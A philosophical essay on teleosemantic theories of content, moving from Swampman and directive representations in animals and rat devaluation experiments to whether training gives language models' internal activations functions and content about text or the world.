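In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroys his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy articles. Davidson believed that Swampman would have no thoughts, because he had never encountered the things his thoughts would be about. Millikan had described a similar double in 1984. As she recalls in *On Swampkinds* (2014), she concluded that it would not believe, intend, fear or hope for anything, because it had the wrong evolutionary history.

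Suppose that the lightning had struck Tom just after he formed his desire. His double's brain would contain an exactly similar state, which would send the double to the Himalayas just as it would have sent Tom. Tom's desire has content because evolution shaped the mechanisms that produced it. But lightning produced the double's state, so on Millikan's theory the double doesn't want to climb Everest or anything else. This is hard to believe. In *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, Richmond describes Swampman weighing up the job market and the risk that automation will make him redundant, which looks very much like the behaviour of someone who wants things.

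Millikan replies that desires form a "real kind", a group whose members are alike for a good reason, so that studying some teaches us about others. Humans are such a kind because they descend from common ancestors and similar conditions have kept them similar. Davidson and Swampman also form a kind, because they have the same physical structure, but no such kind includes both Swampman and humans in general. We can infer that Swampman's mouth probably waters at the smell of food, but only because we know that he duplicates Davidson and that Davidson is human. (A copied neural network would be different, since its resemblance to the original is no accident.) Richmond reports that many philosophers find Millikan's reply conclusive.

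Swampman's lack of shared ancestry with humans is a good reason for leaving him out of human psychology, but a weaker reason for denying that he wants anything. Millikan's theory would allow creatures that had evolved separately on another planet to have desires, although they would share no ancestors with us. Their states and ours would both have to count as desires either because they had similar histories of selection or because they worked in similar ways. If working in similar ways is enough, Swampman has desires too.

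Papineau requires selection because it explains why the desire for ice cream regularly leads people to ice cream, even though it probably takes a different physical form in different people. This would be a mystery unless evolution or learning had favoured each form for having that result. It really is a coincidence that Swampman's state would lead him to ice cream. Papineau admits that most philosophers think Swampman would have desires, but he suspects that they may be tacitly imagining that someone designed him, in which case his states would have purposes. If we still attribute desires to Swampman when we are sure that nobody designed him, Papineau replies that a scientific account of representation may overturn everyday judgements. This reply will persuade only people who already have good reasons to accept the theory, and Papineau agrees that the theory needs independent support.

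Theories that allow functions to arise within a lifetime have a milder consequence. If learning creates functions without help from evolution, as Garson and Papineau argue, Swampman will start to acquire them as soon as rewards change his brain. Shea's definition of a task function also counts outcomes that have helped the individual itself to survive, so a state that gets Swampman fed could come to direct him towards food even if he learned nothing. Shea doesn't apply his theory to full-blown desires, so this would hold at most for simpler states. It would also mean that Swampman's hunger isn't directed at food until he has eaten a few meals, which is only slightly more plausible than the claim that he never wants food.

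## Is a directive representation more than a trigger or a feedback controller?

A thing can have the function of producing an effect without directing anything. The heart's function is to pump blood, which then distributes oxygen and nutrients. But Price (2001) remarks in *Functions in Mind* that it would be very unnatural to describe the heart as telling the blood to distribute them. Ward, who discusses this example, thinks the same is true of a spinal motoneuron. This nerve cell makes a muscle contract when it fires, but on Ward's view it doesn't represent the command "contract".

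Some machines raise the same question. The Watt governor keeps a steam engine running at a steady speed. The engine spins two weighted arms on a spindle. If the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and, through levers, partly close the steam valve. If it slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools until it completes a circuit and turns on the heater. Both are feedback controllers because each responds to a quantity that its own behaviour affects. The arms are supposed to move the valve and the strip is supposed to turn on the heater, but mechanics seems to explain everything they do.

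A trigger, in Ward's terms, is a state that reliably causes one behaviour without representing anything. Millikan's definition of directive representation doesn't clearly exclude triggers. It probably excludes the heartbeat, because the blood's only response is to move when the heart pushes it. But selection has favoured motoneurons and muscles for working together, which makes them a producer and a consumer. The faster the motoneuron fires, the more strongly the muscle contracts, which provides a mapping rule.

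The philosopher William Ramsey raised a similar problem about descriptions in 2007. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but we wouldn't say that its job is to represent them. Ramsey therefore asked what a state has to do within a system to count as a representation, a question he called the Job Description Challenge. Nearly all his examples of representations, such as maps and compass needles, are descriptive, so Ward poses the challenge again for directive states. A good answer has to include blueprints and furniture assembly instructions but exclude triggers. It also has to show what we gain by ascribing content. When a heart doesn't pump, we can already say that it has failed to perform its function, so calling the pumping a satisfaction condition would add nothing.

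### Different functions or different behaviours?

Price thinks we should ascribe directive content only if it helps to explain why some behaviour is appropriate. Someone may raise an arm to wave to a friend or to shield their eyes from the sun. Raising an arm has no single function, so to explain why it was appropriate this time, we have to mention the goal the person represented. A heartbeat always has the same function, so we can explain why it is appropriate without mentioning a goal.

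Ward distinguishes two readings of Price's condition. On the first, a state has directive content if its consumer selects movements that serve different functions on different occasions. Ward objects that this reading makes representation oddly independent of what goes on inside an organism. A bacterium's tail may move it away from danger on one occasion and towards food or light on another. On this reading, representations would have to control its swimming, however simple the bacterium was inside.

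On the other reading, Price also requires that different internal states cause the movement on those occasions, and that the movement's function depends on which state caused it. Bee dances meet this condition, because different dances might prompt the same wing movements, which would take a bee to one place in still air and to another in a strong wind. This reading answers the objection about the bacterium, but it still requires the function of the behaviour to vary. Price imagines a system that always guides an animal back to its birthplace to mate, and denies that this system represents a goal. Ward disagrees. If a single state of the system makes the animal swim in water and fly in the air, ascribing a goal to that state would help us understand how the animal keeps getting home, even if the system never guides it anywhere else.

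The condition that Shea attributes to Price, reaching the same outcome through different behaviours, is closer to this, and Ward grants that some of Price's remarks suggest it.

### Ward's account

Ward holds that a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. For example, a state of a monkey's premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, may cause the monkey to grasp an object. How the monkey grasps it depends on the object's shape, how slippery it is and where the hand starts. Citing the outcome that the state represents explains how the monkey can grasp so many different things. Similarly, a person's intention to get the last ingredient for dinner may lead them to a shop, a neighbour or their own garden.

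The contribution is specific if small changes in the state produce small changes in the outcome. This excludes the cerebellar states that keep someone balanced while they throw a ball. These states help with the throw, but they would help just as much with many other actions, so they don't direct the person to throw. The word "could" means that even if a monkey always happens to grasp things in the same way, its premotor state is a representation if it would have produced a different grasp had the monkey lost a finger.

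Ward concludes that the motoneuron's firing is only a trigger, because it can make the muscle contract in just one way, by releasing a chemical where nerve and muscle meet. The governor's arms can likewise move the valve only through the levers. But a bee dance is a directive representation, because bees adjust their flight to the wind to reach the place. A hen's food call is presumably one too, if chicks run around obstacles to reach her, but a frog's signal is not if it always produces the same snap. If both conditions hold, the Simple Account, on which such states only describe, is right about the frog's signal but wrong about the hen's call.

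This seems to conflict with the view that a state is more directive the more tightly it is linked to action. Ward replies that supporters of that view assume that a state is a representation and then ask what kind of content it has. They may also have a different link in mind. A bee dance has a close link to the bees' arrival at a certain place and a much looser one to any particular wing movements. (Measures of information will therefore give different results depending on which of these we count as the act.)

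### How different must the behaviours be?

If we divide behaviours finely enough, every trigger counts as a representation. For example, a heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and a motoneuron meets its muscle at several junctions, where any large enough subset will make the muscle contract. Ward suggests that the purpose of our explanation may determine which behaviours count as different, and few scientists need to distinguish one junction from another. But then the same state could be a representation for one purpose and not for another. Ward also suggests that two behaviours may be different only if the consumer treats them differently, but worries that this may be circular or may just move the problem to the consumer.

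Ward's own examples suggest another reply, which is to require that the behaviour vary with the circumstances in a way that preserves the outcome. The monkey changes its grip because the object is slippery, and the change keeps the object from falling. Nothing diverts the motoneuron's chemical from a blocked junction to a working one, so the junctions aren't alternatives in this sense. And a heart that speeds up from 80 to 90 beats a minute has itself changed state, whereas Ward's condition is about what one state can do.

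This reply has a less welcome consequence for thermostats. Suppose a thermostat controls three heaters, all wired to one switch. If one heater breaks, the other two still warm the room, but nothing has adjusted to the loss. The switch also has only two positions, so it can't make a specific contribution to the temperature. Now suppose a more elaborate controller normally uses a gas boiler, turns on an electric heater if the boiler fails, and opens the blinds when the sun is out. If we turn its dial from 20 degrees to 21, the room will become one degree warmer, by whichever means is available. The position of the dial seems to meet every part of Ward's condition.

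The dial of an ordinary thermostat with one heater may pass too. The heater might run for ten minutes on a mild evening and for three hours on a frosty one, and this difference keeps the room at 20 degrees. If a slightly different grip counts as a different behaviour, it is hard to say why running for longer doesn't. The Watt governor, by contrast, has no dial. Its arms move with the engine's current speed, while the speed it maintains depends on the weight and length of its parts. It achieves a steady outcome by varying what it does, but no state within it directs it to do so.

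Ward could accept that the dial is a representation, since people use it to specify how warm they want the room, much as an architect uses a blueprint to specify a building. A similar case inside an animal would be harder to explain away. Mammals keep warm by shivering and cool by panting or moving into the shade. If a state of the brain fixes the temperature that all these responses maintain, it meets Ward's condition even though nobody set it. I see no strong reason to deny that this state directs the body to stay at that temperature. This conclusion would be mistaken only if directing a body to stay warm were the same as wanting to be warm.

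The condition excludes not only triggers but also motor programs that can be carried out in only one way, which have no content on Price's view either, as Shea reads it. Ward admits that this is revisionary, but cites surveys suggesting that scientists are often unsure when to describe brain activity as representing something.

That uncertainty is a reason to want a criterion, but not to prefer this one. Consider the state that makes a male hoverfly turn 130 degrees to intercept a female. Perhaps he has only one way of making that turn. Other states in the same system still produce other angles, by a regular rule, and this rule helps to explain how he catches females that approach from different directions. The state's content therefore has some explanatory role even without flexibility. If we count the hoverfly's state as a directive representation for this reason, we will struggle to exclude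 the motoneuron, whose firing rate also varies with the contraction it produces. We would then have to accept that some directive representations are very uninteresting. Ward's condition seems better as an account of what it takes for a state to represent a goal than of directive representation in general.

### Adding a function

Ward defines directive representation by what a state can cause, but notes that a teleosemanticist could instead require the state to have the function of producing the outcome. Such a teleosemanticist might hold that a state directs a system to produce C if selection or learning favoured earlier states of that type for producing C, and those states produced it through behaviours that varied with the circumstances.

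The two versions differ in the case of a paralysed hand. If we take Ward's condition literally, the premotor state no longer represents grasping, because it can't produce a grasp by any route. On the version with functions, the state still represents grasping but goes unsatisfied, like the command to raise a paralysed arm.

They also differ over side effects. Grasping warms the muscles of the hand whichever fingers are used, and a firmer grasp warms them more. The premotor state therefore makes a specific contribution to warming the muscles through different behaviours. Selection favoured such states for grasping, not for warming, so an appeal to function excludes warming from their content.

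The drawback is that this version again requires a history. Swampman could direct his hand to grasp from his first moment on Ward's version, but not on this one.

### Detecting success

Perhaps the important feature of a goal is that an animal stops pursuing it once it has reached it. The philosopher Imogen Dickie proposed in 2015 that a state directs a system to bring about C only if the state stops driving behaviour when the system detects that C obtains. This makes Millikan's test for pure directives a condition on all directives.

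Shea objects that Dickie's condition is too demanding. To meet it, a system must have one state that directs it to bring about C and another that describes whether C obtains, and it must compare the two. Many simple systems can't do this, yet their states clearly help by producing certain results, and we can explain the systems' successes and failures by whether those results come about. Shea agrees that a comparison mechanism can produce pure directives, but he sees it as only one way of having them. If an animal acts until two states match, and one correlates with its current situation and the other with what it tends to bring about, the first will usually be descriptive and the second directive.

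The condition also has to be stated carefully for goals that have no end. A person who wants to stay dry is already dry under an umbrella, but still needs to keep holding it. We could say that the desire stops prompting further steps while nothing threatens its satisfaction, but this is also true of a thermostat's dial. Detecting satisfaction therefore doesn't help to distinguish directive representations from feedback controllers, which detect it too.

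Shea treats the ability to detect satisfaction as one of at least four levels of sophistication:

1. The system has some states that only describe and others that only direct.
2. It can tell when a directive has been satisfied, by comparing it with a description of the same condition.
3. It can use the same internal item to describe a condition at one time and to direct the system to produce it at another, as a rat may do with its place cells.
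4. It can decide which of several directives to act on first.

Pure directives need only the first of these. The fourth becomes useful when an animal can't satisfy two directives at once, for example because food and water are in opposite directions. Differences in the strength of desires usually settle such conflicts. The choice also depends on the chances of success, so a thirsty animal may sensibly go for food if the stream has probably dried up. Shea distinguishes this from practical reasoning, in which an animal works out that it should bring about B because B makes C likely. An animal might rank its goals without being able to find new ways of reaching them.

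An engineer could probably build all four abilities into a heating system, but few people would conclude that the system wanted the house to be warm. It might compare readings with targets, store both in the same format, and give up some warmth to save electricity when the price rises.

### Does the rat want the food?

Psychologists use outcome devaluation to test whether an animal does something because it wants the result. They train the animal to work for a reward, make the reward unattractive, and see whether it goes on working.

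In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and also gave them another type that didn't depend on pressing. The rats got the two foods on separate days in one experiment and in strict alternation within each session in a second. The experimenters then gave some of the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and a control group an aversion to the free food. They did this by injecting lithium chloride so that eating the food coincided with illness, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*.

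Finally, the rats had access to the lever again, but pressing it produced nothing. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the control group. Later tests confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong, so a weaker aversion in the control group doesn't explain the difference.

The rats had to be tested without food because, if pressing had still produced pellets, they could have learned during the test that pressing had unpleasant results. Instead, they seem to have combined what they had learned about the lever with what they later learned about the food. If the sight of the lever had merely triggered pressing, a new aversion to the pellets would not have changed how much they pressed.

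Adams reported in 1982 that this effect can disappear with practice. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses before the devaluation pressed less afterwards. Rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as a control group, even though they too had acquired the aversion. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. Similarly, someone who has gone off sugar might absent-mindedly put it in her tea.

On Garson and Papineau's account of learning, the connections that make a rat press the lever have the function of getting food, because they survived by getting it. The case for giving them that function is at least as strong after 500 rewards as after 100. So a state can still have the function of getting food when the rat no longer acts out of a desire for food. The state may even meet Ward's condition, because if the rat uses whichever paw is nearer, the same state gets the lever down through different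 movements. It would then direct the rat to press the lever, and perhaps thereby to get food, whether or not the rat still liked the food.

A habit can also depend on circumstances in a fairly complex way. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats learned to make a different response to each stimulus. Some of them then acquired an aversion to the sucrose pellets they were earning. All the rats still mostly pressed the correct lever, and those with the aversion pressed it about as often as the others until the pellets were available again, when they pressed less.

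Dickinson argued in 1985 that a rat's lever pressing becomes a habit when the rat no longer experiences getting less food for pressing less, and not because of practice as such. Long training has this effect because a well-trained rat presses at a steady rate. In support, he reported that even brief training can produce a habit if the amount of food depends only loosely on how much the rat presses.

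### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson used such experiments in 1990 to set a standard for explaining an animal's action by its beliefs and desires. They required experimental evidence that the action depends on a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action will cause it. Devaluing the outcome tests for the desire. One way to test for the belief is to make the action prevent the outcome.

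Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that failed a test of this kind. The pigeon had come to peck at a small visual stimulus that always preceded food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking died away because the stimulus no longer preceded food. But once the pigeon stopped pecking, food followed the stimulus again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had believed that pecking prevented the food, getting food by not pecking should have encouraged it to leave the stimulus alone.

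Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no single experiment can settle whether an animal has beliefs and desires, and that the criteria neglect the animal's evolutionary history. Heyes and Dickinson accept the first objection. They answer the second by arguing that evolution can make behaviour look rational in natural surroundings whatever causes it, and that the relevant rationality is that of the individual's own psychological processes.

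Heyes and Dickinson's criteria seem right about desire. Foraging less when a snake is near is good for a salamander, but that doesn't show that the salamander wants to avoid snakes. But Heyes and Dickinson go further and ask how we could know that a bee's map has content for the bee unless it can control behaviour that is rational given that content. A teleosemanticist can answer that we find out what a bee dance represents by asking what dances did for earlier bees. The criteria are better suited to distinguishing desires from other directive states than to deciding whether a state has content at all.

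### What devaluation can miss

An animal that acts on a desire may still fail these tests. Heyes and Dickinson themselves mention rats that work for sucrose solution while hungry. When the rats become thirsty instead, they work differently for the solution only if they have previously had the chance to consume it and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, they apparently haven't learned what the solution is worth to them when they are thirsty.

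Balleine and Dickinson found that after a single pairing of sucrose with illness, rats kept pressing a lever for sucrose until they had tasted it again. They called this incentive learning and concluded that a rat has to learn by experience that it no longer likes the reward. Robert Rescorla then found that rats responded less even without a second taste.

To explain the discrepancy, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence. Half pulled a chain and then pressed a lever, and the other half did the reverse. After one session of earning sucrose with the sequence, eight rats were injected with lithium chloride immediately. The other eight were injected six hours later, a delay that earlier work had shown does not reduce the value of sucrose. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the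 others did, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, all the rats were injected immediately, and half then tasted sucrose again. Tasting it again reduced the first action but had no effect on the second.

Balleine and colleagues infer that actions close to the reward depend on a Pavlovian process, which rests on learned associations between signals and rewards, while actions further from it depend on the value the animal has experienced the reward as having. A rat may therefore perform an action near the reward less often without having changed how much it values the reward as a goal. It may also keep performing a non-habitual action further from the reward because it hasn't yet found out that it dislikes the sucrose.

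Later work also casts doubt on how reliably practice produces habits. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats pressed less for alcohol after drinking some beforehand, even after at least 100 training sessions, though individual rats changed in different ways over time. Delamater, in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity in an action sequence task*, found that rats trained for 20 days and rats trained for 60 were equally sensitive to devaluation by an overall measure. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) reports the reverse of the usual order, with rats insensitive to devaluation after two or eight sessions and sensitive after sixteen.

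The evidence from people is no clearer. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, point out that if an experimenter doesn't make the reward unattractive enough, people will keep working for it because they still want it, and a goal-directed action will look like a habit.

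We should therefore be cautious about Adams's figure of 500 presses, and about calling any particular rat's pressing a habit. But the argument about function requires only some cases in which an animal keeps doing what once got it a reward, whether or not it still wants the reward. The rats that chose the correct lever for pellets they disliked seem to be one.

### What desire adds

A directive representation needs only an outcome that it is supposed to bring about. A desire for food has two further features. It affects behaviour through the animal's beliefs about how to get food, so new information can lead the animal to do something that has never been rewarded. Its influence also depends on the food's current value to the animal, as far as the animal has learned it. The habit of pressing a lever has neither feature. A thermostat's dial can make use of several heaters, but it stays at 20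 degrees after the owners have moved out and no longer need the heat.

This dependence on value doesn't settle whether a desire describes its object as good or only commands, since an aversion could also work just by weakening a command.

Papineau's account of desire fits these results quite well, because he defines desires as states that produce results with the help of beliefs. But the function of producing a result doesn't by itself explain the dependence on value. Suppose Tom wants to climb Everest backward only because he thinks it will make him famous. If he learns that nobody would notice, he will probably lose interest, even though he never acted on the desire and no reward or illness followed it.

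## Can training give a network's internal states functions and contents?

Garson and Papineau argue that learning gives functions to connections in a rat's brain, because the brain keeps the ones that lead the rat to food. An artificial neural network also learns by changing the strengths of its connections, so perhaps training can give functions to parts of the network, and with them contents that don't depend on how people interpret the network.

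### How training changes a network

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit passes a number, its activation, to units in the next layer, and each connection has a weight that determines how strongly one unit affects another. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a credit-scoring network with ten layers of 128 units and about 150,000 connections.

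A large language model is a neural network that takes in text, divided into tokens (words or parts of words), and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) illustrate its pretraining with the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. After "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the model should give "way" a high probability. Suppose it gives "way" a probability *p* of 0.2. The usual measure of its error, called the loss, is

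*L* = −ln *p*,

which is 1.61 here and would fall to 1.39 if *p* rose to 0.25. Gradient descent reduces the loss by changing each weight *w* according to the rule

new *w* = *w* − *η* × (slope of *L* with respect to *w*).

The slope is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes, and *η* is a small number that limits the size of the step. If raising a weight from 0.500 to 0.501 would lower the loss by 0.0004, the slope is −0.4. With *η* = 0.05, the weight rises by 0.02 to 0.52. The computer changes all the weights at once in this way, then repeats the procedure on more text a huge number of times.

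The slope for a connection depends partly on the activation of the unit that sends the signal. If that activation was zero, a different weight would not have changed the prediction, so basic gradient descent leaves the weight unchanged. Only connections that carried a signal on that occasion can change, much as dopamine may strengthen only the connections involved in getting a reward.

### Producers and consumers in a network

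After the words "I ate these", a language model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". Suppose a pattern of activation in a middle layer marks "these" as plural. The earlier layers that generate this pattern could count as its producer, and the later layers that use it to make "apples" more likely could count as its consumer. Goldstein and Levinstein propose that a language model's representations are its activations. Activations depend on the text the model is processing, as a bee dance depends on where the nectar is, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

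A middle layer is a consumer of what earlier layers produce and a producer for later layers, several of which may use the same pattern differently. In a brain, a state often affects the states that affect it, but while a language model computes a single token, signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones, so consumers are easier to find. Gradient descent also adjusts all the layers together to reduce the same loss, so producers and consumers adapt to each other, as Millikan's theory requires.

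### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a form of artificial selection, and that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. But selection seems to need variants. Evolution favoured some beavers over others, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single network, and the slightly different networks that would have done worse never exist. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the ways of encoding the world that would leave a model with no excess error. In keeping with this distinction, its result that models evolve towards these encodings applies only where there is genuine reproduction, selection and mutation.

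Garson and Papineau's account of learning provides a reply, since it requires only that some connections last longer than others because of what they do. In the example above, the weight rose to 0.52 because the connection was affecting the prediction and a stronger effect would reduce the error. If the weight stays near 0.52 for thousands of further steps, it does so because the connection's effects on later predictions led gradient descent to make little net change to it. So what the connection did explains both why the weight reached that value and why it has kept it.

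Kingsbury's objection about hard rocks on a beach is also less troubling here, because connections in a network compete. Once one connection has corrected an error, the others have nothing left to correct. Developers often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a strong connection lasts only if it keeps reducing the loss. Anyone who still requires copying, as Millikan does for direct functions, will also have to explain much of animal learning by derived functions.

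A further difficulty is that training preserves weights, while the states that are supposed to represent things are activations, which the network computes afresh for each text. The same difficulty arises for the rat. Its brain preserved a connection, but food is represented by the connection's activity, which is new each time. Derived functions can resolve the difficulty in both cases. If training gave the earlier layers the function of marking plural words as plural, the activation they produce for a new sentence has the derived function of marking a word in that sentence as plural. As with bee dances, this requires a general rule that connects activations with conditions and covers activations that never occurred in training.

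### Does the network use what researchers find in it?

Researchers often look for representations with a probe, a separate program trained to predict some feature of the input from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information about that feature. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a system carries information from whether the information is useful to the system, whether it is in a format that other parts could use, and whether they do use it. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain information about which object someone is looking at, but not in a form that the rest of the brain can easily use. For an activation to have a consumer, later layers must actually use it.

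The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Li and colleagues found that a probe trained on the network's activations could classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that this doesn't show that the network itself tracks the state of the board, because its activations may record only the list of moves, and the probe may have learned the rules and used them to compute the board from that list.

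*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues found that the network marks each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. When they switched a square from "yours" to "mine" in the activations, the network predicted moves that suited the altered board, so later layers use these activations to predict moves. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the network can even predict suitable moves for boards that no legal game could reach. This suggests that it follows a general rule, which would also give content to activations that never occurred in training.

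*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses a 2024 experiment on ordinary language models by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. Given a prompt stating that the capital of France is Paris, a model correctly output "Warsaw" as the capital of Poland. It did this by adding a certain vector (a list of numbers) to the activations in some of its layers. Without this step, it would have output "Poland". The researchers then added the same vector while the model was processing other prompts. This could change its output from "China" to "Beijing", or from "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". Often, though, the right capital only moved up the model's ranking of possible outputs, and in 37% of cases adding the vector had no effect.

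We have less reason to ascribe content where nobody has done such an experiment. Abdou and colleagues found that language models' activations for two colour words tend to be more similar when the colours themselves are more similar. Williams doubts that this is enough for representation. Brain cells may differ slightly in hue, and their hues might happen to match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those hues. We would also need to know that later layers respond to how similar two colour activations are.

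Wu (2026) sets a stricter standard in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishing statistical encodings, which a system processes according to their position among other patterns, from representations, which it processes according to what they are about. But a mechanism can't respond directly to what a state is about. Muscles respond to how fast a nerve cell fires, and a network's later layers respond to numbers. Teleosemanticists look instead at why they came to respond that way.

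Altering an activation can show whether later layers use it, but not what it represents. A vector that leads a network to output "Warsaw" may have the function of naming capitals correctly, or only of continuing a text as people usually would.

### Text or the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that some states of language models represent things outside language. In the journal version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they set two conditions for this. The state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

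Coelho Mollo and Millière think the first condition is easy to meet, because what people write depends partly on how things are. Most people, like models, have only an indirect link to enriched uranium. To show that models can meet the second condition, they distinguish a model's immediate function, predicting the next token, from further functions that it may perform by predicting tokens. They describe two ways training could establish further functions that involve the world.

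Pretraining is one kind of training that might give internal states functions. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so working out the situation a text describes is more efficient for a network than memorising sentences. Othello-GPT predicts moves by keeping track of the board, and Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that its activations have the function of carrying information about the board. They make this claim only for limited domains, because few kinds of text follow rules as strict as those of a game.

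*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) rejects this conclusion, arguing that the activations of pretrained models represent only co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together). *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) similarly argues that if language models have any beliefs, those beliefs are about statistical correlations between tokens.

An example from Williams helps to decide between these views. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people have heard yet, and a model still answers "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to continue the text as people would. Williams thinks pretraining supports the second description, because it rewards the most likely continuation, even if that continuation is false.

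*Task Ecologies* makes this limit precise. Two states of the world are linguistically equivalent if, after any text, the probabilities of the possible next tokens are the same in both. Pretraining can't teach a model to distinguish such states, so it can't teach a model about a change of capital that has no effect on what anyone writes. But most facts people write about do affect the text, so we still have to ask whether a model's internal states represent those facts or only their effects on the text.

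Shea prefers unmediated explanations, which favours the ICML paper in the case of "Warsaw". The activation that leads to this answer correlates with what the capital is and with what people write. The correlation with what people write directly explains why the model's loss is low. If we cited the capital instead, we would have to add that people usually write the truth about capitals. So pretraining seems to give this activation content about text.

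But this content need not be a statistic. The frog's signal represents food in front of the frog, not how often small dark things have turned out to be food. Similarly, although statistics explain how the network came to produce a certain activation after "The capital of Poland is", the activation would represent something about this particular text, for instance that the next word is "Warsaw". Whether it would describe the text or direct the model to continue it is a separate question.

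The Othello example is harder to interpret because the list of moves determines the position, which makes the position a feature of the text as well as of the board. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the rules of Othello are like a grammar that allows some sequences and forbids others. Game records with misprints would let us distinguish the real position from the one the text implies. Suppose a record gives one move wrongly, but the later moves fit the real board. A network trained on many such records would predict better if it could detect the misprints and recover the real positions. Its activations would then help by matching the real board, even when the written moves implied a different one. No equally simple feature of the text would explain their usefulness, so we would have a good reason to say that they represent the board. This argument supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim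 about limited domains, but it doesn't extend to "Warsaw".

The other way is fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who compare pairs of answers and always prefer the more truthful one. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely. Activations that help the model give such answers survive because they carry information about the facts, so carrying that information becomes their function. Like the frog, the model doesn't have to be right every time.

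But judges can only reward what they believe to be true. If they all thought that Sydney was the capital of Australia, training would favour "Sydney". The ICML paper concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards human beliefs rather than towards the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that developers use judges only because they are usually right, and would stop using any who weren't. The truth of the judges' beliefs would then help explain why the training took the form it did. This reply is plausible for questions that someone can check, but much less so if developers never discover certain mistakes, or if they want answers that people like whether or not they are true.

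The ICML paper's argument also doesn't cover all fine-tuning. When a model is scored on whether a program it wrote runs correctly, the reward doesn't depend on a judge's belief about the result. In a later blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robots controlled by networks that learn from images, bodily states and actions together. Some activations in these networks persist because they help the robot achieve physical results. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the contents of a network's states may not match any human concept. If so, a probe that looks only for human categories could miss them.

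Critics have also objected that fine-tuning is too minor a part of training to determine whether a model's states have content, since pretraining produces most of the model's abilities. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that having content is different from being capable, since simple animals have states with content and an impressive system might have none. This is a good answer, but fine-tuning can give content about the world only to states that changed or survived because of their effects on the scores.

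### Is it the wrong kind of selection?

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2023) accepts that training involves real selection but argues that it selects for the wrong thing. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so natural selection tests its signals against the world it has to survive in. Training tests a language model only on whether it produces suitable language. The people who judge its answers are in contact with the world, but they give the model only a score for a piece of text. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection with the world derives from theirs.

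He imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their use of words such as "heavy" and "outside" gradually changes as they adapt to weaker gravity and air they can't breathe. But the model will keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

This example doesn't show that the model's states lack content. Teleosemanticists should expect a state to keep its old content when the surroundings change, because content depends on history. If a frog moved to a pond full of drifting pellets, it would go on snapping at them, and on Millikan's theory its signals would still represent food. The example does show that the model's states depend on the world only through text, as in the case of Kraków, so the same question remains of whether they represent the text or what the text is about.

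Cojocariu also contrasts the model with a frog whose signal stops when the fly goes away. But many human beliefs, such as Anna's outdated ones about her fridge, don't depend on their objects in this way.

Cojocariu's strongest point is that nothing is at stake for the model. Teleosemanticists developed their theory for animals that have to eat and escape from predators, and he argues that it applies only when selection puts the system itself in contact with what it represents. But the theory of functions contains no such restriction. A can opener has a function although it needs nothing, and a beaver's slap can represent danger although the slap benefits other beavers. A baby otter learns what to eat from its mother, not by trying everything itself. The otter's learning mechanism did evolve because it helped otters survive, and nothing similar is true of a language model. This might be a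 reason to deny that a model has interests of its own, but it isn't clearly a reason to deny that its states have content.

### Do copied weights keep their functions?

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a version of Swampman for language models, in which an untrained network's random initial weights happen to be exactly those of a fully trained model. They hold that the network's states represent nothing, because no training explains why it has those weights, though even brief training would begin to give its states functions. They also imagine a network that has only been pretrained but happens to end up with the weights of a fine-tuned model. On their view, its states have whatever contents pretraining can provide, but none that come from fine-tuning.

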